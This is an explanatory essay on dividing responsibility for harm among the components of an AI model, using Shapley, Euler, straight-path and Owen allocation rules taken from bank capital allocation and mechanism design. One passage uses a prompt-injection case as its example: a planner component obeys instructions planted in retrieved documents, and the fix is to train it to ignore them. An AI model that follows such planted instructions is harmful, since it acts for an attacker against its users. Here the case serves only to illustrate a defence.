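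Another mistake is to calculate the shares in stages, for instance with one model that converts faults into incidents and another that converts incidents into harm. Sui and Tang give an example in which the first stage squares one of two inputs and the second takes the square root of the sum of the squares. Allocating each stage separately and multiplying the results gives shares of 0.71 each, but the correct straight-path shares are 0.53 and 0.88. Both pairs sum to 1.41, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

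### Eleven financial frameworks

In finance, too, risk does not always scale in proportion. Sui and Tang examined eleven frameworks that banks, insurers and clearing houses use to set capital and margin requirements. They proved whether each of three rules produces shares that add up to the total, though some of these results hold only for a restricted range of portfolios.

| Rule | Adds up throughout | Adds up on a restricted range | Fails |
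|---|---|---|---|
| Euler allocation | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Straight-path allocation | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 3 | 0 |

These results are about mathematical models of the frameworks, and Sui and Tang don't claim that the models match any bank's software. We also can't use the eleven frameworks to estimate how often the rules fail elsewhere. The reasons for the failures are more useful, because AI products can have the features that caused them.

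The most common is a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the current positions. In Sui and Tang's example, two trades have levels *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the required capital is the larger of

2 + *u*₁ + *u*₂ and 1 + 3*u*₁ + 2*u*₂

With both levels at 1, the second formula applies and the capital is 6. With no trades, the capital is still 2 under the first formula, so the trades added 4. The Euler shares are 3 and 2. Their sum of 5 is more than the trades added, but it falls 1 short of the full capital because the shares leave out the fixed 1 in the second formula.

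On the straight path, the first formula applies until both levels reach one third, with rates of 1 and 1. Over the remaining two thirds, the second formula applies, with rates of 3 and 2. The shares are therefore 1/3 + 2 = 2.33 and 1/3 + 4/3 = 1.67, which sum to the 4 units that the trades added. The Shapley value also allocates 4 units, but splits them 2.5 and 1.5. Both rules leave out the 2 units required without any trades, so the bank has to account for those separately. The same applies to the harm that remains in an AI product when every component is a reference version.

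Past results can also act as a fixed amount. Suppose capital is the larger of this month's position and 1.5 times the average of last month's and this month's positions. If the positions were 3 last month and 1 this month, the capital is 3. This month's position accounts for 0.75 of that, and the other 2.25 would remain even if the bank sold everything. Similarly, if the assistant's owners apply their limit to a rolling average, part of each month's figure comes from versions that are no longer running, and no team can reduce that part.

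One standard for calculating margin on derivatives increases the requirement for concentrated positions in a way that resembles compounding harm. Doubling a very large position multiplies that part of the margin by 2.8. The Euler figures for that part add up to one and a half times its actual size, and the straight-path rule corrects this.

The straight-path rule fails for the Basel Committee's standardised approach to market risk, where a small change in positions can switch the calculation to a different formula and make the required capital jump. A simple AI example is a safeguard that stops working once a component's fault level passes 0.5. If harm is zero below that level and 10 points above it, the rate of change is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the rule allocates none of the 10 points. The Shapley value can handle the jump because it compares whole configurations instead of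 using rates. But it needs a defined result for every combination of components, so it works only on a restricted range for three of the frameworks.

### Adding up, fairness and guidance

Straight-path shares can violate Denault's no-overcharging condition even when they add up to the total risk. Boonen and colleagues studied insurers, for whom selling twice as many policies usually less than doubles the risk, because independent claims partly cancel out. In one of their examples, two lines of business have a combined risk of 1.058, and the straight-path shares are 0.190 and 0.868. Each share is below its line's stand-alone risk. But a group made up of the whole first line and half of the second would have a share of 0.624, more than its stand-alone risk of 0.604.

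They proved that this can't happen if the risk function is concave, which roughly means that each additional unit of business adds less risk than the one before. For other cases, they suggest assuming that half of a line always has exactly half of that line's losses, as it would if another insurer took a fixed 50%. Under that assumption, risk scales in proportion, so the Euler rule applies. It gives shares of 0.104 and 0.954 and charges the same group 0.581. Boonen and colleagues proved that these shares never overcharge a group under the risk measures they consider, which include expected shortfall but not value-at-risk.

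They acknowledge that a manager usually can't take part of a business and leave, but they worry that managers would reject a method that charges them more for being in a larger firm. This concern applies less to the assistant. Its teams have to be charged more than their stand-alone harms because their components cause more harm together, and the owners can show them the joint tests that prove it.

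Boonen and colleagues also adapted Tasche's result to these cases. Shares that add up to the total can guide small changes correctly only if the rates themselves sum to that total. The assistant's rates sum to 178, so its owners can't have one list of shares that both adds up and guides small changes correctly. Reducing the planner's fault level by 1% lowers the harm by 0.8 points, as the planner's Euler figure of 80 predicts. The planner's straight-path share of 47 would predict a reduction of only 0.47 points.

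## The Shapley value, which averages over every order

If the owners charge components in order of arrival, the charges always add up to the total, but retrieval's charge is 10 points if it comes first and 58 if it comes last. The *Shapley value* removes this dependence on order by charging each component the harm it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing what people gain by cooperating. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, which compares the main rules that banks use, concludes that the Shapley value offers the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties and the computation required.

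### Calculating the shares

Three components can arrive in six orders. Each row of the table gives the charges for one order.

| Order of arrival | Retrieval (A) | Planner (B) | Tool runner (C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 58 | 20 | 22 | 100 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| C, B, A | 58 | 32 | 10 | 100 |
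| Average | 31 | 47 | 22 | 100 |

Listing orders soon becomes impractical, since ten components can arrive in about 3.6 million orders. But the harm a component adds depends only on which others are already there, not on their sequence. For *n* components, the share of component *i* is therefore

Σ [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!] × [F(S and *i*) − F(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out *i*, *s* is the number of components in S, and F(S) is the harm when only the members of S are at today's fault level. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. For retrieval, this gives 10/3 + 40/6 + 10/6 + 58/3 = 31.

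*Sharpening Shapley Allocation* points out that the two largest weights go to a component's stand-alone harm and its with-and-without contribution. With ten components, each of these has a weight of 1/10, while the harm the component adds to any particular group of four others has a weight of 1/1,260.

The Shapley value takes more work to compute for an AI product than for a bank. A bank can find the risk of any group of trading desks by adding up the profits and losses it has already stored for each scenario. The assistant's owners have to run the system again for each group of components. They can save work by sampling orders, but the components' shares add up to 100 in every order, so a correct total doesn't show that they have sampled enough.

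### Splitting each interaction equally

If the owners know the interaction terms, they can compute the Shapley value without going through the orders. A term enters the total when the last member of its group arrives, and that member is charged for all of it. Retrieval arrives after the planner in half of all orders and before it in the other half, so each is charged an average of 15 of the AB term's 30 points. In a group of any size, every member is last equally often, so the Shapley value splits each term equally among its members.

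| Term | Points | Retrieval | Planner | Tool runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone harms | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A and B | 30 | 15 | 15 | – |
| B and C | 12 | – | 6 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 100 | 31 | 47 | 22 |

The shortcut also works when some terms are negative. For components X, Y and Z, where the separable-costs method assigned Z too little, the pair terms are −12 for XY, −8 for XZ and −9 for YZ, and the three-way term is 20. Splitting each term equally among the components in it gives X 16.7 points, Y 16.2 and Z 18.2, the same ranking as their with-and-without contributions.

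### The conditions behind the rule

Shapley showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A component that adds no harm to any group has a share of zero.
- Two components that add equal harm to every group of the others have equal shares.
- If the harm is the sum of two kinds of harm, each component's share is the sum of its shares of the two kinds.

(Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three conditions, because its first combines adding up with the zero share.) The proof is short. By the last condition, the owners can divide each of the seven terms of F separately. Components outside a term's group add nothing to that term, so their share of it is zero. The group's members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and the adding-up condition then fixes the size of each share.

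Whether the rule suits responsibility for harm depends on whether these conditions do. For example, whether a team gets a zero share depends on the reference version its component is compared with. Suppose a monitor is so badly configured that it catches nothing. If the reference version is "no monitor", the broken monitor changes nothing and its team's share is zero. If the reference version is a working monitor, the team shares responsibility for all the harm that a working one would have stopped. Owners who want teams to answer for omissions therefore have to use a working monitor as the reference.

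The condition on sums suits average harm, because the owners can divide financial losses and privacy leaks separately, then add each team's two shares. Csóka and Pintér (2014), in *On the impossibility of fair risk allocation*, doubt that the condition is natural in finance, because two portfolios partly offset each other when a firm combines them. Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, shows that the condition conflicts with standard deviations. Dividing two independent losses separately gives shares that sum to 7, but the standard deviation of the combined loss is only 5. If the assistant's owners limit harm in the worst 5% of months instead of average harm, they also can't expect separate divisions of financial losses and privacy leaks to add up.

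As Csóka and Pintér recount, Young replaced this condition and the zero share with a requirement that is easier to defend to a team. If a component adds no more harm to any group than it did before, its share must not rise. Together with adding up and equal treatment, this requirement again leaves only the Shapley value. The separable-costs method violates it. When the Tennessee Valley project became $3 million more expensive, the charge for power fell. The Shapley value would have raised each of the three charges by $1 million.

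Csóka and Pintér proved that, for the risk measures finance theorists prefer, no rule can always satisfy this requirement, equal treatment and Denault's no-overcharging condition together. In their example, a firm has three divisions, and the second can guarantee a profit of 1 by joining with either the first or the third. No division can guarantee a profit alone, nor can the first and third together, and all three together can guarantee only 1. The Shapley value gives the second division 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. The first two therefore receive 5/6, although they could guarantee 1 without the third. The only allocation that gives every group at least what it could guarantee on its own gives the second division the whole profit.

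This conflict doesn't arise for the assistant, because compounding faults require the reverse of the no-overcharging condition, which is that every group is charged at least the risk it would create alone. The Shapley value meets this reverse condition whenever no interaction term is negative, because it charges a group for every term inside it and for a share of the terms that link it to other components.

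### When one team could prevent the harm cheaply

Equal treatment is the hardest condition to accept. Suppose the planner's team could eliminate the 30-point AB term for $2,000 by training the planner to ignore instructions in retrieved documents, while the retrieval team would have to spend $40,000 to screen every document. The Shapley value still assigns each team 15 points because it uses only the measured totals, which don't include repair costs. It also doesn't account for how often each component fails. If retrieval lets through one planted instruction in 1,000 tasks and the planner follows one in ten of those, the Shapley value still splits the resulting harm equally between them.

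The case for equal shares is that the harm required both faults, and repairing either one would have prevented all of it. But people usually hold someone more responsible for harm they could easily have prevented, and here that is the planner's team. Equal splitting also gives each team only part of the benefit of a repair it pays for.

A *weighted* Shapley value can reflect the difference. If the owners give the planner four times the weight of retrieval, the AB term splits into 24 for the planner and 6 for retrieval. However, the weights then need their own justification. If they follow repair costs, each team has a reason to exaggerate its costs, and a team that finds a cheaper repair gets a larger share of the blame. It seems better to keep the equal split as a description of today's harm and to consider repair costs when deciding who should fix what. The owners should then not present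 the 15 points as a finding of moral fault.

### Why the straight path gives the same shares

The straight-path allocation also produced 31, 47 and 22, although it uses rates of change instead of orders. Owen (1972) explained in *Multilinear Extensions of Games* why the two methods agree for functions that, like F, match the measured totals wherever every level is 0 or 1 and are linear in each level between those points.

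Take any term of F, with coefficient *k* and *m* members. When all levels equal *t*, the term is *kt*ᵐ, and it rises with one member's level at the rate *kt*ᵐ⁻¹. The average of that rate as *t* goes from 0 to 1 is

∫₀¹ *kt*ᵐ⁻¹ d*t* = *k*/*m*

which is an equal split among the members. Since this holds for every term, the two rules agree on the whole of F.

Random arrival times give a more intuitive proof that the Shapley value equals the straight-path share. Let each component arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1, so that all orders are equally likely. If retrieval arrives at time *t*, each of the others has already arrived with probability *t*. At *t* = 0.5, the four possible groups of others are equally likely, and retrieval adds (10 + 40 + 10 + 58)/4 = 29.5 points on average, which equals its rate halfway along the straight path. The same match holds at every *t*, so averaging retrieval's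 addition over all arrival times, which gives its Shapley value, also gives its straight-path share.

The Shapley and straight-path shares can differ when the harm function raises a level to a power above 1. In the earlier example, the planner's team changed its scale and the AB term became 30*as*², which moved the straight-path shares of that term to 10 and 20. The Shapley shares stay at 15 each because the rule uses only the totals with levels at 0 or 1. The owners don't need to define "half as faulty", but they learn nothing about partial repairs from the shares.

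The Shapley and straight-path rules also give different shares for the two independent losses. Chen gives each loss's Shapley share as the average of its stand-alone risk and its with-and-without contribution. This is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for the smaller loss and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for the larger, while the straight-path shares are 1.8 and 3.2. They differ because the Shapley value treats each loss as indivisible. Aumann and Shapley (1968) extended the value to infinitely many participants, none of whom matters individually, in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*. If the owners cut both losses into thousands of thin slices that arrive in random order, about half of each loss is present at the halfway point, and the average converges on the straight-path shares.

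Seog and Shin therefore recommend the Shapley value for decisions about whole divisions and the Aumann–Shapley rule for gradual changes. The Aumann–Shapley rule also suits very large numbers of participants. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to simulated populations of AI agents and notes that the calculation is the same as integrated gradients, a common method for explaining which inputs drove a neural network's output.

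### The rules side by side

| Rule | Retrieval | Planner | Tool runner | Sum | Smaller loss | Larger loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Stand-alone, scaled | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 5 |
| With-and-without | 58 | 80 | 40 | 178 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| With-and-without, scaled | 32.6 | 44.9 | 22.5 | 100 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Separable costs | 30.9 | 46.1 | 23.0 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
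| Euler | 58 | 80 | 40 | 178 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Straight path | 31 | 47 | 22 | 100 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Shapley | 31 | 47 | 22 | 100 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

For the assistant, the rules that add up differ by less than 8 points for any component. Whether the owners choose a rule that adds up matters far more than which of those rules they choose. With two components, separable costs and the Shapley value always agree, because both components have the same remaining benefit.

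The rules can disagree more sharply when the total is the larger of two quantities. In *Reduced Form Capital Optimization*, Li, Offengenden and Burgy (2019) consider a bank that has five business units and must meet two capital requirements, one based on the riskiness of its assets and the other on their size. The first requirement adds up to 900 across the units and the second to 1,000, so the bank needs 1,000. The table shows three of the units.

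| Unit | Risk-based requirement | Size-based requirement | Stand-alone, scaled | Euler | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 250 | 212 | 250 | 218 |
| C | 150 | 250 | 212 | 250 | 228 |
| D | 250 | 150 | 212 | 150 | 186 |

The scaled stand-alone figures treat all three units alike. Euler allocation leaves out the risk-based requirement, since a small change in it would not affect the bank's capital today. The Shapley value includes both requirements, because the risk-based one is larger for some groups of units. Li and colleagues consider this more sensible, as it gives unit C a reason to reduce a requirement that could become the larger one later. But if unit C reduces that requirement, its share falls while the bank's capital stays at 1,000, so the Euler figure is still the better guide to what a small change would save today.

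### Credit for safeguards

In the earlier example of two independent monitors, the first one added removes 90 points of harm and the other removes 9. Averaging over both orders gives each monitor a Shapley credit of (90 + 9)/2 = 49.5. Scaling the with-and-without figures gave the same result, but only because the monitors are identical. If one monitor instead catches only half of the harm, the two together remove 95 points. The Shapley credits are then 67.5 for the stronger monitor and 27.5 for the weaker one, while the scaled with-and-without credits are 85.5 and 9.5.

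Averaging makes a monitor's credit less sensitive to the number of backups. The Shapley credit falls from 90 points for a monitor working alone to 49.5 with one backup and 33.3 with two, whereas the with-and-without credit falls to 0.9 with two. The disadvantage is that useless duplicates also get credit. If a team adds an exact copy of a monitor that removes 90 points, and the copy misses the same harm, each gets 45 points even though the copy prevents no additional harm.

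Safeguards can also have negative shares. Suppose a planner would cause 100 points of harm, and a filter reduces this to 10. With "no filter" as the reference version, the planner's share is 55 and the filter's is −45. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* proposes two ways to remove negative shares for banks that need every share to be positive. One sets them to zero and scales down the rest, giving the planner 10 and the filter 0. The other drops the minus signs before scaling, giving the planner 5.5 and the filter 4.5. The second method makes no sense for a safeguard, because it counts prevented harm against the filter's team. The owners should either accept negative shares or credit safeguards in a separate calculation.

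### Where one component ends and another begins

The Shapley value splits each interaction term equally among the components in it, so the shares depend on how the owners draw the boundaries between components. Suppose they redraw the planner as two components, one that decides whether a passage is an instruction and one that decides whether to act on it, and harm results only if both fail. The 30-point AB term is now split among three components, at 10 points each. The planner's total share of the term rises from 15 to 20, and retrieval's falls from 15 to 10.

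| How the owners list the planner | Retrieval | All planner components | Tool runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 31 | 47 | 22 |
| Two stages that must both fail | 24.5 | 57 | 18.5 |
| Two stages, where either failure is enough | 37.5 | 37 | 25.5 |
| Two copies that each handle half the tasks | 31 | 47 | 22 |

In every row, the total is 100 points and the planner as a whole would cause the same harm in any combination with the other components. Splitting the planner by traffic volume leaves its share unchanged, because each copy takes part in half of each interaction. Splitting it by stages can move its share by 10 points in either direction. Other rules have the same problem, often a larger one. For example, splitting the planner into two stages that must both fail would raise its scaled with-and-without share from 44.9 to 62.

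Merging components also changes the shares. If the owners list retrieval and the planner as one component, their combined share falls from 78 points to 75, and the tool runner's share rises from 22 to 25. Where faults compound, teams therefore benefit from listing their components as one.

This makes some published results harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues added up the shares of each agent's actions and found that a few agents usually drove an extreme event. But if a crash requires two actions by one agent and one by another, this method assigns two thirds of the crash to the first agent. Treating each agent as a single participant would assign half to each.

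### Allocating to teams first

The *Owen value* reduces the problem by grouping components into teams. It averages only over the orders in which each team's components arrive consecutively. In effect, it first divides the harm among teams, then each team's share among its components. If one team owns both stages of the redrawn planner, the shares return to 31 for retrieval, 47 for the planner (23.5 for each stage) and 22 for the tool runner.

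With teams, the equal-splitting shortcut splits each interaction term equally among the teams involved, then splits each team's part equally among its components in that interaction. If one team owns retrieval and the planner, the 18-point term gives 9 points to the tool runner and 4.5 to each of the other two, and the full shares are 29.5, 45.5 and 25. *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (1993) adapts Owen's path calculation to teams. In this example, retrieval's share is the average of 10 + 30*s* + 18*st* as *s*, the planner's level, and *t*, the tool runner's level, vary independently between 0 and 1.

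The Owen value protects the other teams when one team relabels its own parts, but it makes the shares depend on the organisation chart. Moving retrieval into the planner's team adds 3 points to the tool runner's share without any change to the product. The owners should therefore recalculate last period's shares under the new structure before comparing periods.

Banks face this problem at several levels, since their divisions contain desks, which contain trading books. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* notes that if a bank calculates shares separately at each level, the shares of a division's desks need not sum to the division's own share. In the assistant, the separate shares of retrieval and the planner sum to 78, but the two have a share of 75 when treated as one team. The bank can use the sum of the desks' shares as the division's share, scale the desks' shares to match the division's,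 or restrict the orders it averages over.

*Organising the allocation* (2016), by Li, Naldi and colleagues, takes the last approach with the *constrained Aumann–Shapley method*. According to *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018), the method combines the Shapley and Aumann–Shapley rules and restricts the possible orders to those within each business unit. *A conflict resolution strategy for capital allocation?* reports that it samples orders of whole trading books instead of individual trades, which makes it about a thousand times faster. Barclays introduced it for some of its capital measures, and Yadong Li, who works at the bank, said that disputes between desks over those measures had stopped. This is encouraging, but Li helped devise the method and was speaking within a year of its launch, and the desks may have stopped arguing for reasons other than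 its fairness.

*Sharpening Shapley Allocation* warns that restricting the orders hides relationships between units in different parts of the bank. In an AI product, these relationships may matter most, since the planner and the tool runner can do serious damage together even if they belong to different departments. Armstrong's routing shares add up at every level without this restriction, because each group's weight is divided among its members, but they don't measure harm.

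### Risks that multiply

The problem of boundaries disappears when risk is a product of factors and the analyst divides its logarithm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study from December 2025, did this for nine kinds of attack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. It models the expected yearly damage from each as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

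and compares each factor with and without AI assistance. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, so expected damage rises from $1 million to $8 million. In dollars, the doubling adds $1 million if it comes first and $4 million if it comes last. On a logarithmic scale it always adds the same amount, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. No averaging is needed, and each factor's Shapley share is simply

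log(value with AI / value without AI)

Here the total has doubled three times. The attackers account for one doubling and the chance of success for two, so their shares are 33% and 67%. Splitting the chance of success into separate steps of the attack would not change the attackers' logarithmic share, because the logarithms of the steps add up to the logarithm of the overall chance.

In the study, the most important factor varied from one kind of attack to another, though it was never the number of attempts per attacker. With the AI models of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine cases. These results depend on estimates of AI's effect, which nine human experts supplied for one kind of ransomware attack and a language model playing five invented experts supplied for the rest. Where the two could be compared, the model's estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers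 were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. Some of the negative shares arose because the model gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

Logarithmic shares also don't measure the amount of harm. They would be 33% and 67% whether damage rose from $1 million to $8 million or from $1 billion to $8 billion. The Shapley values of the increase in dollars would be $2.5 million and $4.5 million in the first case and a thousand times as much in the second. The percentages also don't show whether risk rose at all, because the study divides each share by the sum of the shares' absolute values. If one factor doubles and another halves, their shares are 50% and −50%, and the total hasn't changed.

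The assistant's owners couldn't use this approach. Their total is zero when every component is a reference version, and zero has no logarithm. More importantly, they have to keep the assistant under 60 points, and they can't compare a share of the logarithm with a limit in points.

### Banks' contributions to systemic risk

Financial regulators have a problem much like that of the assistant's owners. They want to limit the risk of a crisis across the financial system, but their rules apply to one bank at a time. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) proposed a method for dividing system-wide risk among banks and illustrated it with a sample of large international ones. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* uses the Shapley value to calculate shares that add up exactly to the system's risk, and shows how regulators could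 set capital requirements from these shares. A bank's share depends on its size, its own riskiness and its exposure to the same shocks as other banks.

Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio proved in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (2016) that a bank's share rises more than in proportion to its size, other things equal. The two independent losses behave the same way. If the smaller one doubles from 3 to 6, its Shapley share more than doubles, from 2 to 4.6. A rule requiring every bank to hold the same percentage of capital would therefore set the requirement too low for the largest banks. The assistant's components behave differently. If only the planner's fault level changes, the planner's share changes in exact proportion, because the level enters each term of F once.

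Regulators also have to rely on a model to estimate the risk of every group of banks, since they can't rerun a financial crisis with one bank missing. The assistant's owners can rerun their system in a test environment with components removed, so they can check the group risks used to calculate each component's share.

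## What each rule leads the teams to do

The owners should judge each charging rule by the decisions it leads the teams to make. Suppose each team minimises its monthly charge plus its own costs. Costs and benefits are also measured in points, with one point equal to what the company would pay to prevent one point of harm.

### A repair that should go ahead

The planner's team can halve its component's fault level for 30 points a month. Total harm would fall from 100 to 60, so the company would prevent 40 points of harm at a cost of 30. But the team compares the cost with the fall in its own charge.

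| Rule | Charge today | Charge after the repair | Saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With-and-without (or Euler) | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Stand-alone, scaled | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Shapley (or straight path) | 47 | 23.5 | 23.5 | −6.5 |
| With-and-without, scaled | 44.9 | 24.2 | 20.7 | −9.3 |
| Stand-alone | 20 | 10 | 10 | −20 |

Only the unscaled with-and-without charge makes the repair worthwhile for the planner's team. Under the Shapley value, the planner's charge falls by 23.5 points, which is 59% of the 40 points of harm the repair prevents. The other 16.5 points go to retrieval, whose charge falls from 31 to 20.5, and the tool runner, whose charge falls from 22 to 16, though neither team worked on the repair. The planner's team will therefore turn down the repair if it costs between 23.5 and 40 points.

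The teams could make a deal, since the other two would still gain if they covered the 6.5 points that the planner's team is short. But the planner's team would have a reason to exaggerate its shortfall, and each of the other two would prefer that the other cover it.

Scaled stand-alone charges break even here by coincidence. They can also encourage too much spending. The logging service from earlier leaks 10 points' worth of data and interacts with nothing. It accounts for 10 of the 50 points of total stand-alone harm, so its charge is a fifth of the new total of 110, or 22. The logging team would therefore spend up to 22 points to prevent 10 points of harm.

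### A launch that should not go ahead

Now suppose the assistant has no tool runner yet, and retrieval and the planner cause 60 points of harm. A tool runner would earn its team 30 points a month but add 40 points of harm, so the company would lose 10 points.

| | Shapley, before launch | Shapley, after | With-and-without, before | With-and-without, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25 | 31 | 40 | 58 |
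| Planner | 35 | 47 | 50 | 80 |
| Tool runner | – | 22 | – | 40 |
| Sum | 60 | 100 | 90 | 178 |

Under the Shapley value, the tool runner's team is charged 22 points, keeps 8 and launches. Retrieval's charge rises by 6 and the planner's by 12, although neither component has changed. With-and-without charging assigns all 40 points to the tool runner's team, so it doesn't launch. Every other rule in the first table would charge the team 25 points or less, and it would launch.

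The last two columns also show a weakness of with-and-without charging. If the tool runner earned 50 points instead of 30, the company would want it. But launching it would raise retrieval's charge by 18 and the planner's by 30, and those teams would get none of the benefit. They would have good reason to block it, for example by refusing to build an interface or delaying a security review. The Shapley value gives them the same motive, but a weaker one.

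Baldenius's *Ownership, incentives, and the hold-up problem* studies a similar conflict between divisions that must bargain with each other. In its model, a company that owns both divisions does best to give their managers only weak financial incentives, because the managers then bargain more cooperatively and invest more. This is an argument for keeping charges low where one team needs another's consent.

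### Why the charges can't add up

A team has the right incentive for every decision if its charge changes by exactly as much as total harm whenever it alone changes its fault level. The difference between its charge and F must then stay the same when its own level changes, though it may depend on the other teams' levels. We can therefore write the three charges as

F(*a*, *b*, *c*) + *h*₁(*b*, *c*) for retrieval

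F(*a*, *b*, *c*) + *h*₂(*a*, *c*) for the planner

F(*a*, *b*, *c*) + *h*₃(*a*, *b*) for the tool runner

If these always add up to F, then

2F(*a*, *b*, *c*) = −*h*₁(*b*, *c*) − *h*₂(*a*, *c*) − *h*₃(*a*, *b*)

We can show that this is impossible for the assistant using the eight configurations from the replacement experiment. We add the values for those with one or three faulty components and subtract the values for those with two or none. For F, this gives 10 + 20 + 10 + 100 − 60 − 20 − 42 − 0 = 18, the three-way interaction term, so the left side comes to 36. The function *h*₁ doesn't depend on retrieval's level, so its value is the same whether the retrieval service is faulty or fault-free. We add one of these values and subtract the other, so they cancel. The same happens with *h*₂ and *h*₃, so the right side is 0. Because the two sides differ, no such charges exist.

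The argument works for any number of components. Charges can make every team bear the full marginal harm of its choices and always add up to the total harm only if no interaction involves all the components.

Without the ABC term, the assistant's total would be 82 points, and suitable charges would exist. Each team's charge would be its stand-alone harm plus the full value of every pair term that includes its component, minus the pair term that doesn't.

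| | Stand-alone harm | Pair terms it pays | Credit for the other pair | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 10 | 30 + 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Planner | 20 | 30 + 12 | 0 | 62 |
| Tool runner | 10 | 0 + 12 | 30 | −8 |
| Sum | 40 | 84 | 42 | 82 |

The tool runner adds 22 points of harm, yet the owners pay its team 8 points. Fixed transfers between the teams could make the starting amounts look fairer, but they can't remove the credit, which grows as retrieval and the planner get worse together. If the planner's team halved its fault level, the tool runner's team would go from receiving 8 points to paying 1, so it would lose from a repair that helps the company.

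Adding the logging service as a fourth component makes exact charges possible again, even with the ABC term, because no interaction involves all four components. However, the logging team must then get a credit of 36 points for the ABC term, in which its service has no part. The charge for the service's own leaks would reduce this to a net credit of 26 points a month.

### Getting honest answers about costs

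Economists have studied charges like these as a way to get people to report truthfully what only they know. William Vickrey proposed such a scheme in 1961 and Edward Clarke another in 1971. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves considers an organisation whose divisions affect one another only through head office's decisions. Managers who care only about their own division's results may send head office false information to get a decision that suits them. Groves adds a payment to each division's result so that its manager gains whenever the whole organisation does. Head office needs no extra information to calculate these payments.

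The assistant's owners could use the same idea. They ask the planner's team what the repair would cost. If the answer is below 40, they order the repair and cut the team's charge by 40, however low the answer was. The true cost is 30, so an honest team gains 10. If the team said 45, the owners would cancel the repair and the team would lose the 10. If the owners instead reimbursed whatever cost the team stated, the team would say 39. Under Shapley charges, the repair saves the team only 23.5, less than the 30 it costs, so the team would claim a cost above 40 to avoid doing the work.

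In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Laffont and Maskin (1980) studied groups choosing how much of a shared good to buy, where one number describes each person's preferences. They proved that payments must have Groves's form if they vary smoothly with people's answers, make honesty each person's best choice and lead to the best decision. These payments can sum to zero only if a certain derivative, taken across all the participants, is zero. For the assistant, the corresponding derivative is ∂³F/∂*a*∂*b*∂*c* = 18.

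With two people, the payments could not balance under Laffont and Maskin's assumptions. With three or more, they balanced for one family of quadratic preferences but not for several others, and Laffont and Maskin conjectured that the quadratic case was the only interesting exception. When participants may have any preferences at all, no Groves scheme balances. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* attributes this 1977 result to Green and Laffont. According to *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012), either the scheme then runs a deficit or money leaves the group and its members are worse off.

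Cooperation between teams causes a further problem. Laffont and Maskin proved that, when everyone's answer can affect the decision, no such scheme works if even one pair of participants can coordinate. Under with-and-without charges, for example, if retrieval and the planner both became fault-free, harm would fall by 90 points but their combined charges would fall by 138, so the two teams would be willing to spend 138 points on a joint repair worth 90.

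### When only the total is visible

The owners can charge the teams separately because the replacement experiment shows what each component does. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers the harder case in which a group produces something together and nobody can observe each member's effort. It proves that if the members divide the whole output among themselves, no rule for dividing it leads every member to make the efficient effort.

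Border (2004), in lecture notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short version of the argument. In the assistant's case, each team's charge must rise by one point when total harm rises by one point. With three teams, the charges then rise by three points in total, but they can rise by only one if they must add up to the total harm. Border shows that rules with sudden jumps have the same problem. When harm rises slightly, nobody knows which team was careless, so every team's charge must rise enough to deter it from carelessness.

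This result applies even if components don't interact. If the assistant's harm were 10*a* + 20*b* + 10*c* and the owners saw only the total, they could not give all three teams the right incentives with charges that add up to that total. If they could measure the three levels, they would charge each team for its own term. Component tests therefore leave a much smaller problem, which arises only from interactions that involve every component.

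Holmström's solution is to have someone outside the team, such as the firm's owner, run a scheme that doesn't balance. In Border's example, each member gets a bonus if output reaches a target and nothing otherwise. The assistant's owners could similarly fine every team 31 points in any month when harm exceeds 60. The planner's team would then pay 30 for the repair to avoid the fine. But if reducing harm to 60 took repairs by two teams, neither would make its repair unless it expected the other to do the same. A team could also make its repair and still be fined because harm happened to exceed 60 that month.

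With-and-without charges also need an outside party, because the owners collect 178 points for 100 points of harm. The company can keep the other 78, but it shouldn't judge the department that holds the money by the size of this surplus, because the planner's repair would halve it. The owners would then collect 99 points for 60 points of harm, leaving a surplus of 39.

### Handing back the surplus

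One compromise is to charge each team its with-and-without contribution and give it a fixed rebate. Rebates of 27 for retrieval, 33 for the planner and 18 for the tool runner reduce the charges to the Shapley shares of 31, 47 and 22, which add up to 100. Since the rebates don't depend on what the teams do, the planner's team still lowers its charge by 40 points by making its repair.

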